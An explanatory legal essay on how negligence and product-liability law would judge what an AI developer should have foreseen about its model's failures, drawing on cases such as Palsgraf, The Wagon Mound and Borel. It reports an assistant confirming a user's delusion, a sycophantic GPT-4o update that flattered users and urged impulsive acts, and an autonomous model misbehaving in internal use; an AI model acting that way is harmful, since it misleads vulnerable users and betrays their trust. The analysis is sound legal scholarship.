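# What a developer should be expected to know about how its AI model fails

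## What does it mean to say that a developer should have known?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is one that people can use in many ways its developer (the company that trained and released it) did not choose in advance. When such a model causes harm, a court or regulator may have to decide what the developer should have known about how it fails. Judges have long asked the same question about makers of drugs and machines. The question is harder to answer for AI because no developer can list beforehand everything its model will do.

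Suppose that an assistant built on such a model holds 50 million conversations a day, and that in one of every 200,000, typically after hours of talk, it confirms a user's delusion. That is 250 conversations a day, or about 91,000 a year. One of these users stops taking his medicine after the assistant agrees that his doctors are poisoning him, and he comes to serious harm. His family sues. The developer's lawyer argues that nobody could have foreseen this, and the family's lawyer replies that the developer should have looked for it.

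It may be true both that nobody at the company foresaw the failure and that somebody would have, given a month and a budget to look for it. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that AI developers are often in this position because people have poor instincts about how models misbehave, so whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on how diligently the developer has studied its model. If so, a developer that does little testing will foresee few failures, and a rule based only on what it foresaw would reward it for not testing. Courts avoid that result by treating some kinds of ignorance as equivalent to knowledge.

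### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and willful blindness

Actual knowledge is what the developer knew at the time. The evidence for it is usually internal messages, test reports and complaints. If an engineer had written to the head of safety about six conversations in which the assistant endorsed a delusion, the family would need little other evidence that the developer knew.

The law treats a developer as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which is called constructive knowledge. In *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), a suit over an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court defined it as what a company should have known "based on information that was reasonably available or obtainable", if that information would have moved a prudent person to act. Obtainable information includes information outside the company's own files. The court held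 manufacturers to the standard of an expert in their field, who keeps up with the science and may have to run tests. It assessed their knowledge as of the date they distributed the product.

An older line of cases requires less. In *Zdunek v. Thomas* (Wisconsin, 1934), the court repeated the general rule that a person who has reason to inquire, and the means to do so, is responsible for whatever a proper inquiry would have shown. That rule applies only when some fact should have made the person curious, whereas an expert has a duty to test even without such a fact. So "you should have looked" can mean that the developer ignored a hint, or that it had no hint because it never ran the tests a competent developer runs. The second accusation is harder to prove, since the family must first show what competent developers do.

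Willful blindness is closer to actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court's test, stated in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a rival's deep fryer from a unit sold abroad, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its own version, but didn't tell him about the copying. He found no obstacle. The Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known of the patent.

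The same Court rejected a looser test that required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. A developer that worries about long conversations but never tests them may therefore be reckless or negligent, but it is not willfully blind under this definition. A developer that thinks the failure is likely and orders its safety team to leave long conversations out of the sample probably is willfully blind. The distinction matters most where a statute requires knowledge. Where "should have known" is enough, the family does not have to prove that anyone deliberately avoided learning about the failure.

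### How developers look for failures

What reasonable inquiry would reveal depends on the methods at hand, and AI developers have three main ones.

An evaluation is a planned test that measures how often a model does something under set conditions. For the long-conversation example, a team might script 2,000 conversations in which a simulated user voices a delusion, let each run for a hundred exchanges, and count how often the assistant agrees.

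In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. For example, a psychiatrist might spend an afternoon posing as a deluded user. This can show that a failure is possible, but usually not how common it is. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) quote the definition in a US executive order of 2023, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and point out that it doesn't specify who should search, with what resources or for which flaws. They compared six exercises from public reports. Some developers had used hand-picked experts, some had used crowds of paid workers, and some had used language models. In one exercise, participants who were short of time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to provoke. A court therefore learns little from hearing that a developer red-teamed its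 model unless it also hears what the team was looking for and how long it had.

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence of how a released model behaves and what harm follows. The evidence might be complaints, users' ratings, or a sample of conversations that reviewers read. Only monitoring covers the model's actual users, and some of them may already have come to harm by the time the developer collects the evidence.

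### Four groups of failures

A failure mode is a harmful or wrong behavior that recurs in a model, rather than a single bad output. A developer could have found some failure modes earlier than others, and may have had no way to find some of them at all.

Some failures are already known. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that general-purpose systems regularly invent names, quotations and sources. People have already sued over allegedly libellous output. A company releasing a chatbot today cannot plausibly say that it was unaware of this problem. Any dispute will be about how often its own model invents things and what the company did about it.

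Developers can discover other failures by testing before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that the company missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the planned evaluations had generally looked good, and so had an A/B test that compared the ratings and habits of a small share of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Managers weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched. The rollout finished on a Friday, the fault was clear by Sunday, and the company began a full rollback on Monday.

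Much of the evidence in this case predates the launch. That matters because a post-mortem is written with hindsight, which makes any failure look easy to find. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and researchers there were already studying emotional reliance on the model. After the rollback, the company began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* interprets the same facts as signs of a premature release.

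A third group of failures appears only when the model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, a fault that may not appear until the agents do real work. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited, monitored use by the company's own staff. Existing evaluations had not captured this behavior. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had observed, and restored access after strengthening the safeguards. A developer can therefore find some of these failures without releasing the model to the public. Once it has turned an observation into an evaluation, it can test the next model for the same failure before release.

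Finally, there are failures that no available method would reveal. One example is a 1975 case, recounted in *Feldman v Lederle*, in which a hospital transfused blood infected with hepatitis and neither the hospital nor the blood bank could have discovered the infection. The court declined to impose strict liability, which is liability without fault. A clear AI example is hard to give, because any failure that people can describe has already been found. The argument will be over whether anyone could have found it by the date of release.

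How we classify the long-conversation example depends on what the developer thought to test. A random sample of ten thousand conversations would probably contain no instance of the failure. A test aimed at deluded users in long conversations might find one in a day, because the failure may be common among those users even if it is rare overall. Perhaps a reasonable developer would not have thought to run that test in 2022. But by May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) had provided a public hint by describing safety updates for risk that emerges gradually over time. A developer that released the assistant after that date would find it much harder to claim that the problem could only have been discovered through use.

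### Why it matters that the model is general-purpose

A bank's credit-scoring model does a single task, so its developer can set aside past loans whose outcomes are known, run the model on them and count the errors. Wang and colleagues explain that such a test has an obvious target and a clear boundary, and that outsiders can repeat it. General-purpose models lack these advantages. The EU's AI Act defines them by their generality, as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that others can build into many systems. Developers train a language model of this kind by hiding words in huge amounts of text and having the model predict them, which does not give the model a specific purpose.

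When a model has no fixed intended use, its developer has no natural list of things to test and may learn what people want from the model only by watching them use it. In its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. An assistant also accepts anything a person can type, and often pictures and speech, whereas a credit model takes a form with set fields.

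The model learns this behaviour during training. No engineer writes a rule telling it to agree with deluded users, so nobody can find the fault by reading the rules. In the later stages of training, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

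Models also change often. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. A developer may know a good deal about a version it no longer offers, but tests of that version are only indirect evidence about the next one.

A deployer, a company that builds a model into its own product, might run a companionship app, instruct the assistant to be supportive at all times and let it remember months of conversation. The rate of confirmed delusions could then rise well above one in 200,000 without any action by the developer. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks that a developer has a stronger claim of unforeseeability when third parties have retrained its model and it now behaves quite differently. A model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, would narrow that defence by preventing a developer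 from blaming a modification that it "knew or should have known the release would enable". The inquiry would then be about what other people were likely to do with the model rather than the failure itself.

Wang and colleagues conclude that many eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee, but they do not think this should exempt developers, who keep control of the core system. There is also a practical reason to expect a lot of developers, which is that society relies heavily on the leading ones to discover the risks of their own models, as Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

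### Where the standard has effects

The most familiar setting for this claim is a negligence lawsuit. The plaintiff must prove, among other things, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and nobody can take care against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated. According to Choi, it is enough that the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm, even if not its details. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) expect plaintiffs to argue that the company knew or should have known that users would rely on the model's answers, and to support this with design discussions and test data from the company's files. Such a claim about users is far easier to prove than a claim that the company should have known of one rare failure.

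The standard also applies to warnings. Under *Feldman v Lederle*, a drug maker that knows or should know of a side effect must warn of it, even if the drug is as safe as anyone could make it. A developer that should have known about the delusions might likewise owe users a warning, whether or not it could have trained the behaviour away.

Regulators can apply the idea before anyone is hurt, by requiring developers to look for possible harms. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain models to assess before release whether those models could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that such an assessment can find much if it ignores how people will use the model.

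Lastly, companies face the question each time they decide whether to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI had favourable numbers but a few uneasy testers, and it went ahead with the release. It has since committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

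## How does negligence law decide what was foreseeable?

To win a negligence suit in a US court, the family in the long-conversation example would have to prove that the developer owed the man a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that he would not have come to harm but for the breach, that the harm was not too remote from the breach (proximate cause), and that he suffered an injury for which courts award damages. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) finds that state courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides duty, while breach and proximate cause are usually left to a jury.

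Courts ask a slightly different question about foreseeability for duty, breach and proximate cause, and a developer that wins on any of the three wins the case. For duty, they ask whether the developer should have had people like this man in mind at all. For breach, they ask how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand, compared with the burden of preventing it. For proximate cause, they ask whether the harm that happened resembles the harm whose risk made the conduct careless.

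### Duty and the dispute in *Palsgraf*

American lawyers have argued about where foreseeability belongs in negligence law since 1928, when the New York Court of Appeals decided *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. Two railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they dislodged his small, newspaper-wrapped package. It held fireworks, but nothing about its appearance showed this. The fireworks exploded on the rails, and the shock knocked down some scales many feet away, which struck Helen Palsgraf. The court rejected her claim by four votes to three.

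Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, treated the case as one about duty. The guards may have been careless toward the man with the package, but nothing warned them of danger to a woman standing so far away, so they had not wronged her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes the whole world a duty not to create unreasonable risks. In his view, once somebody has been careless, the court only has to decide how far to trace the consequences. He admitted that judges stop at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice, and called this "practical politics" rather than logic. Prosser (1953), in *Palsgraf Revisited*, counted thirteen judges who heard the case at its various stages, seven of whom would at least have left it to a jury.

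The man who stopped taking his medicine was a user of the assistant, so his family should have little trouble showing that the developer owed him a duty. If he had instead attacked a neighbour who had never used it, she would be in Mrs Palsgraf's position. Choi expects that some courts might find that a developer owes no duty to such distant victims, while others would prefer to address their claims under proximate cause.

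*Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) describes a comparable claim from Minnesota, *Diehl v. 3M* (2019). A driver who had been inhaling 3M's dust remover hit a woman on a public sidewalk, and she sued the company. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the court of appeals revived it because, on the facts she alleged, 3M could reasonably have foreseen this kind of misuse. One judge dissented, thinking the link between a household cleaning product and a car accident too remote.

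Courts disagree even about what must be foreseeable. *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction. According to Abungu's summary, nearly all courts considered foreseeability in deciding duty, and often called it the most important factor. But they split roughly equally between emphasising the foreseeability of the harm, of harm to the particular plaintiff, of the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most examined the particular facts of the plaintiff's injury, and only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant had created some general range of danger. Abungu thinks little has changed since. A judge who examines the particular facts may well find a bizarre conversation unforeseeable, but one who considers chatbots and vulnerable users in general probably won't.

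In 2010 the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts proposed removing foreseeability from duty altogether. The Institute is a body of lawyers whose summaries of the common law influence courts but do not bind them. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and a judge who wants to make an exception must give a reason of principle or policy that covers a whole class of cases. The jury then considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty.

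Steenson finds that Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska have adopted the Restatement's position that foreseeability is not part of duty, although Arizona later refused to presume that everyone owes a duty. Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have rejected it. Wisconsin had already reached a similar position by following Andrews. Minnesota still treats foreseeability as part of duty but sends close cases to the jury, which brings it nearer to the Restatement in practice.

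An Iowa case, *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), shows how the change can help a plaintiff. A storm blew part of a dismantled trampoline from a yard onto a road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The trial judge accepted the owners' argument that they could not have foreseen this and dismissed the suit. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's approach and reversed the dismissal. The approach a court takes may determine whether a jury sees an AI developer's internal test reports, because a judge who finds no duty can end a case early, sometimes before the plaintiff's lawyers have seen the reports.

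### Breach and the cost of precautions

To decide whether a developer breached its duty, jurors imagine a reasonable person in its position and consider how likely an injury was, how severe it might have been and what precautions were available. They do not need to find that anyone could have predicted the exact injury. Abungu retells an example in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Likewise, a developer that carelessly skips a test is just as careless if no injury results, though nobody can sue until somebody is hurt.

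Judge Learned Hand expressed these factors as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, the useful comparison is between B and the amount by which the precaution reduces the expected loss, P × L.

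We can apply this to the long-conversation example with invented figures. Suppose that one in every 1,000 confirmed delusions leads to a serious injury, and that the average loss is $500,000. The chance of a serious injury in any one conversation is then one in 200 million, and the expected loss is a quarter of a cent. The assistant holds about 18 billion conversations a year, so the expected loss is about $45.6 million a year. Suppose also that a safeguard for long conversations would cost $6 million a year and prevent half of the injuries. It would save about $22.8 million a year, so the developer should adopt it. The developer would not have to spend $300 million a year on people to read every long conversation, even if they could prevent every injury.

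This calculation uses the true failure rate, which a developer that has not tested its model doesn't know. If the developer assumed that the failure was a thousand times rarer, it would expect losses of only about $46,000 a year, and the safeguard would not seem worth its cost. The jury would therefore have to consider whether the developer should have measured the rate.

The same formula applies to the decision to test. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and a reasonable developer would have seen a 5% chance of finding a failure this common. Finding it would let the developer prevent $22.8 million of harm for $6 million, a gain of $16.8 million in the first year. Five percent of that gain is $840,000, which is more than the test costs, so the developer should run it. If it didn't, its ignorance of the failure rate would be a poor excuse. Lawyers would fight over the 5% figure, because developers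 rarely write down how likely they think a test is to find something. Evidence of what other companies test would help establish it, although courts do not treat an industry's custom as conclusive.

The formula's result also depends on whose losses go into it. Steenson reports that in a 2017 Texas case about a robbery at an apartment complex, Justice Willett illustrated the Hand formula with dialogue from the film *Fight Club*. A car company's employee explains that he multiplies the number of cars by the failure rate and the average out-of-court settlement, and that the company orders a recall only if the result exceeds the recall's cost. The employee counts what the company expects to pay, but Hand's L is what the victims lose. Because some victims never sue and others settle for less than they lost, a developer that used the employee's method would take too few precautions.

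### Must the kind of harm be foreseeable, or the way it came about?

To decide proximate cause, jurors compare the injury with the risk that made the conduct careless, and the result depends on how they describe the injury. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) reports that critics have complained for more than a century that almost any consequence can be made foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing the events differently. Most AI cases are likely to depend on this choice of description. Three British decisions from the early 1960s show how judges have handled the problem.

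The modern rule comes from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. Its crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into a bay in New South Wales. According to *Figuring Foreseeability* (Owen, 2009), molten metal then set fire to cotton floating on the oil, and the oil caught fire. The fire damaged a dock. After hearing a distinguished scientist's evidence, the trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, but this harm was minor and the owners claimed nothing for it.

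Under *In re Polemis*, an English precedent of 1921, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. On appeal, the Privy Council abandoned that rule. It held that a defendant is liable only for the kind of damage a reasonable person should have foreseen, so the defendant was not liable for the fire. The judges thought it unjust to make someone pay for any disaster that followed directly from slight carelessness. In *Palsgraf*, by contrast, Andrews thought that fairness required a careless person to make good the injuries that flow from the carelessness, and that the law stops short of this only because it has to stop somewhere.

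In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered what counts as a "kind" of damage. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps burning around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. The younger one tripped over a lamp, which fell into the hole and broke. Paraffin vapour exploded, and he was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the claim. The House of Lords allowed it because the workers should have foreseen that a child might burn himself with a lamp, and an explosion was just another way of being burned. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably.

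Nine months later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the England and Wales Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on similar-looking facts. A factory kept a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius under loose covers of asbestos cement. Somebody knocked a cover into the liquid. Two workers moved closer to see where it had gone, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. His lawyer argued that the company should have foreseen burns from splashing, and that an eruption was only a bigger splash. The judges disagreed because the eruption came from a chemical change in the cover that nobody had suspected, although factories in Britain and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years.

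The victims in *Hughes* and *Doughty* both suffered burns, and both defendants could have foreseen some kind of burn. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, distinguished them because nobody in *Doughty* knew the covers were dangerous. That difference is real, but it depends on treating the cover as the source of danger. Everyone in the factory knew that a bath of molten cyanide was dangerous. If the judges had described the bath as the source, *Doughty* would have looked much more like *Hughes*.

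The harm in the long-conversation example allows the same choice:

| Description of the harm | Should the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| A user relied on something false that the assistant told him, and came to harm. | Yes. Developers already know that their models produce false statements. |
| During a long conversation, the assistant reinforced a user's delusion, and he came to harm. | Perhaps. It depends on the date, and on what competent testing would have shown by then. |
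| After hours of talk, the assistant agreed that this man's doctors were poisoning him, and he stopped taking his medicine. | Almost certainly not. Nobody can predict an individual conversation in such detail. |

Abungu expects plaintiffs in AI cases to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. *Hughes* is a good answer to a developer that insists on the narrowest description, since no accident is foreseeable in every detail. Even Cardozo accepted in *Palsgraf* that a defendant need not have foreseen the particular way an accident would happen. *The Wagon Mound* counts against the broadest description, because the dock's owners would have won if "the oil caused damage" had been specific enough.

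That leaves the middle description, where each side could cite a British case. The family would compare the assistant to the lamp, arguing that the developer knew it tended to agree with users and that here it did so with unusually bad results. The developer would compare it to the asbestos cover, arguing that it expected some bad advice, as the factory expected some splashes, but that nobody suspected an assistant would behave differently after hours of conversation. Documents from before the injury might settle the matter. If the developer's tests had shown the assistant becoming more agreeable as conversations grew longer, the comparison with the cover would fail.

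The developer is also in a weaker position than the factory, because it is the maker of its product, and courts expect makers to know more about their products than buyers do. The factory had bought its covers from a reputable manufacturer. After the accident, experiments by Imperial Chemical Industries showed that such a cover erupted whenever it sank into liquid above 500 degrees. The manufacturer was not the defendant, but it might have found it harder than the factory did to explain why nobody had tried this earlier.

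American courts similarly ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. But Abungu finds that most courts look at the specific injury, and that a claim may fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. In *Hoyt v. Gutterz* (2013), a suit over an assault outside a bar, the Iowa Supreme Court conceded that no straightforward rule determines how generally to describe the harm. It left the choice to the jury where plausible descriptions lead to different outcomes and a judge could choose between them only arbitrarily. Under that approach, many AI cases would go to trial.

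### Knowledge at the time, and hindsight

Courts assess a defendant's conduct by what people knew, or should have known, when it acted. The best-known British example is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, spinal anaesthetics given for minor operations left two men paralysed. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, because anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that this could happen. A textbook later warned of the danger, and Lord Justice Denning said that a hospital that ignored the warning would be negligent, but that the court must not judge the 1947 accident by what was known in 1954.

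The rule is hard to follow because jurors already know what happened. As the Privy Council put it in *The Wagon Mound*: "After the event even a fool is wise." Knowing that a harm happened makes it seem more likely than it did beforehand, so jurors may overestimate P in the Hand formula. Hindsight also makes the relevant warning easier to notice. The family's lawyers would show the jury a single transcript, in which the man's delusion might be obvious from the first page, but the company's reviewers would have had to find that conversation among 50 million on the same day.

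Tests that engineers run after an accident can mislead in the same way. Once people know what to type, they may reproduce the failure in an afternoon, which makes it seem that anyone could have found it. The experiments after the *Doughty* accident made the eruption look inevitable, but before the accident the factory had no particular reason to test what would happen if a cover sank in the bath. The jury has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have thought of the test in advance, and the ease of running it afterwards is weak evidence of that.

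Evidence from before the injury is a partial remedy. In *Doughty*, Lord Justice Harman found it striking that two men had gone to look over the edge of the bath, which they would hardly have done if they had expected an eruption. In a case against a developer, dated test plans, complaints and published research can similarly show what people were worried about. But the workers' behaviour showed only what they believed, not what an expert would have found by investigating. If a developer's safety team expressed no concern in its emails, that may likewise be only because nobody had investigated.

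The parties may also disagree about which date to use when judging what the developer knew. A factory has usually finished supplying a machine on the day it sells it, but a developer that runs an assistant on its own servers supplies it again in every conversation. The family could therefore argue for using the day of the man's last conversation. If forty users had complained since the release that the assistant confirmed delusions, the developer could no longer rely on its ignorance at launch.

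## How much must a manufacturer find out about its own product?

A manufacturer has less excuse for not knowing its product's dangers than the factory in *Doughty*, which had bought its asbestos covers rather than made them. American courts expect manufacturers to know what an expert in the field would know, as in *Feldman v. Lederle*, but they disagree about whether a manufacturer should be liable for a danger that no expert could have discovered.

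### The expert standard in *Borel*

The leading American case, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), also concerned asbestos. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided it under Texas law. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and finished each day with his clothes full of dust. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs. Surgeons removed a lung the next year, and he turned out to have mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before the trial, and his widow continued the suit against the insulation makers.

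The evidence available to those companies went back decades. A case of asbestosis in a textile worker appeared in the medical literature in 1924. By the mid-1930s doctors generally accepted that asbestos dust was dangerous, and there were reports of the disease among insulation workers. But in 1945 the first large survey of such workers, in navy shipyards, found only three cases and described the work as relatively safe. In 1965 a survey of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found signs of asbestosis in almost half.

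The two surveys differed so much because asbestosis usually takes ten to 25 years or more to show, and 95% of the men in the 1945 survey had done the job for less than ten. A company that read only the 1945 survey's conclusion could have sincerely believed that its insulation was safe. An expert would have seen that the researchers had looked too early. A developer can make the same mistake with an assistant that confirms delusions only after hours of talk. Thousands of ten-minute test conversations would not reveal the problem, and an expert should realise that they were too short.

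None of the makers had warned insulation workers during Borel's career, and none had tested how its products affected them. The jury found four of the six remaining companies negligent and all six strictly liable, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the strict liability verdict. The court held that a manufacturer must at least keep up with scientific discoveries and is presumed to know what they reveal. It considered the duty to test even more important. The amount of research had to be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and a maker could not rely only on others to warn of those dangers. A developer that read every paper on chatbots and delusions but never tested its own model would therefore not meet this standard.

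The judges also discussed a case about a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one recipient in a million. Its maker had to warn of that risk because the disease was serious enough that people would want to decide for themselves whether to take the vaccine. In the invented figures used earlier, the assistant seriously injures about 91 people a year. If it had 90 million users, that would also be about one in a million each year. A developer that knew of the risk and gave no warning might therefore not be excused because the injury was rare.

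The duty to test is limited in ways that help defendants. In Massachusetts, for example, a plaintiff can use a skipped test as evidence that a design or warning was defective, but can't sue over the skipped test alone. The skipped test is also irrelevant unless it would have revealed something useful. The family in the long-conversation example would therefore need someone to run the test now, on the version of the model that the man used, which could be difficult if the developer has withdrawn that version.

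### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Since the 1960s, American courts have often held the makers of defective products strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness. A product can be defective because the factory made it badly, because its design is unsafe, or because it lacks a necessary warning. The third kind raises a difficulty, because nobody can warn of a danger that nobody could know about. Defendants who raise the state-of-the-art defence argue that the best scientific and technical knowledge available when they supplied the product would not have revealed the danger.

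In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that defence altogether. Asbestos workers and their families had sued, and the makers replied that until the 1960s doctors thought only textile workers, who breathed far more dust, were at risk. The court assumed this was true and still ruled for the workers. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, so the maker's reasons for not knowing about the danger are irrelevant.

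They gave practical reasons too. A maker can insure itself and raise its prices, which spreads the cost of injuries among everyone who profits from the product or uses it. A trial about what scientists could have discovered in a given year would be slow, expensive and confusing for jurors. And the state of the art depends partly on how much the defendants' industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for injuries from dangers they failed to discover gives them a reason to spend more.

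The first of these reasons is weak where the danger is unknowable, because an insurer cannot easily set a premium for it. The argument about research is stronger, particularly for AI. Much of what anyone knows about how the leading models fail comes from the companies that build them. If none of those companies studied long conversations, each could cite the whole field's ignorance as proof that a failure in such conversations was undiscoverable.

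Two years later the same court changed course in the tooth-discolouration case, *Feldman v. Lederle*. It limited *Beshada* to its own facts and observed that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". But it required the manufacturer to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available or obtainable. Its reasons were that the manufacturer is the expert, often tests the product itself, and put it on the market for profit.

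This change in the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose nobody can now establish what a competent test of the assistant would have shown on the day of its release. The family would lose under the usual rule because it could not prove that the developer should have known about the failure, but under *Feldman* the developer would lose. A developer that had never looked for the failure would struggle to show that it would not have found it by looking.

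*Feldman* also bears on which date a court should use. The child took the antibiotic from 1960 to 1963. Her expert thought the company should have started investigating in 1956, when an article reported that tetracycline, the family of drugs involved, built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. The company's expert replied that the early reports of staining in people concerned cystic fibrosis patients who had taken massive doses. The trial judge looked only at what the company knew in 1960. The New Jersey Supreme Court called this an error, because the company had proposed a warning to the regulator by November 1962 but kept selling the drug without one until December 1963. A family suing over an assistant could cite this ruling to argue for using the date of the man's last conversation.

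In California, the injured person has to prove that the danger was knowable, but the maker is held to a high standard of knowledge. *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) concerned an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard. The California Supreme Court held that a maker must warn of any danger that the best science generally accepted at the time had revealed or could have revealed. This is stricter than negligence in one respect. A company whose own tests contradict the published science might reasonably decide not to warn, and so avoid liability for negligence, but it would still be strictly liable. Likewise, a developer whose evaluations found no problem with long conversations could not rely on those evaluations if the scientific community already knew of one.

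Justice Mosk, who disagreed with part of the decision, doubted that this difference often matters in practice, since both kinds of claim require that the maker knew or should have known of the risk. Justice Broussard noted that in California a person can also claim that a product's design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and he thought the state of science might be irrelevant to such a claim. The majority did not decide that question.

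Massachusetts judged warnings by hindsight, relying partly on *Beshada*, until its highest court decided *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998). A woman's silicone breast implants had ruptured, and the gel had scarred her chest muscles. The maker's warnings to doctors left out the consequences of escaping gel. The court recognised that only a few states still used hindsight, and it ruled that a maker would no longer be liable for failing to warn of a risk it could not reasonably have foreseen or discovered through reasonable testing before sale. The change did not help the defendants, because the jury had also found them negligent.

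The American Law Institute had recently approved the same approach in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting them makes it not reasonably safe. The commentary adds that a maker must test its product reasonably before selling it, and that courts will treat the maker as knowing what those tests would have revealed. This emphasis on testing suits AI better than a standard that relies mainly on published science, because there may be no outside research on a new model when its developer releases it.

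### Warnings after the sale

*Vassallo* also requires a maker to warn of risks that come to light after the sale. Under Section 10 of the same Restatement, a reasonable seller would give this warning if it knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk, can identify the people in danger, and can reach them effectively. Those people must also be unlikely to know of the risk already, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

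Sellers of ordinary goods often cannot identify the users. According to the law firm Nutter, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts town's claim about toxic chemicals in caulk at a middle school partly because the school was not an end-user the seller could have identified. A developer that runs an assistant on its own servers usually has an account for each user and can put a notice on the screen. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may not know who is using it.

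The commentary to section 10 treats constant monitoring of products after sale as too burdensome for most sellers, with makers of prescription drugs and medical devices as the main exception. But a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious hidden risk may have to investigate. Monitoring is less of a burden for a company that already stores its users' conversations and studies them to improve the product.

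### The European development-risk defence

Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person did not have to prove that the maker knew or should have known of the defect. The maker could escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

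In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the European Court of Justice held that a producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, whatever the industry's usual practice, provided that the knowledge was accessible at the time. The British statute asked what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered, and the Commission objected that this excused a company that was no worse than its competitors. It lost because nothing showed that British courts would depart from the Court's standard when interpreting the statute.

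The Court's adviser illustrated accessibility by comparing research in an international English-language journal with research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. By that standard, a paper about chatbots and delusions that anyone could read online would almost certainly count against a developer, while a rival's unpublished test results probably would not.

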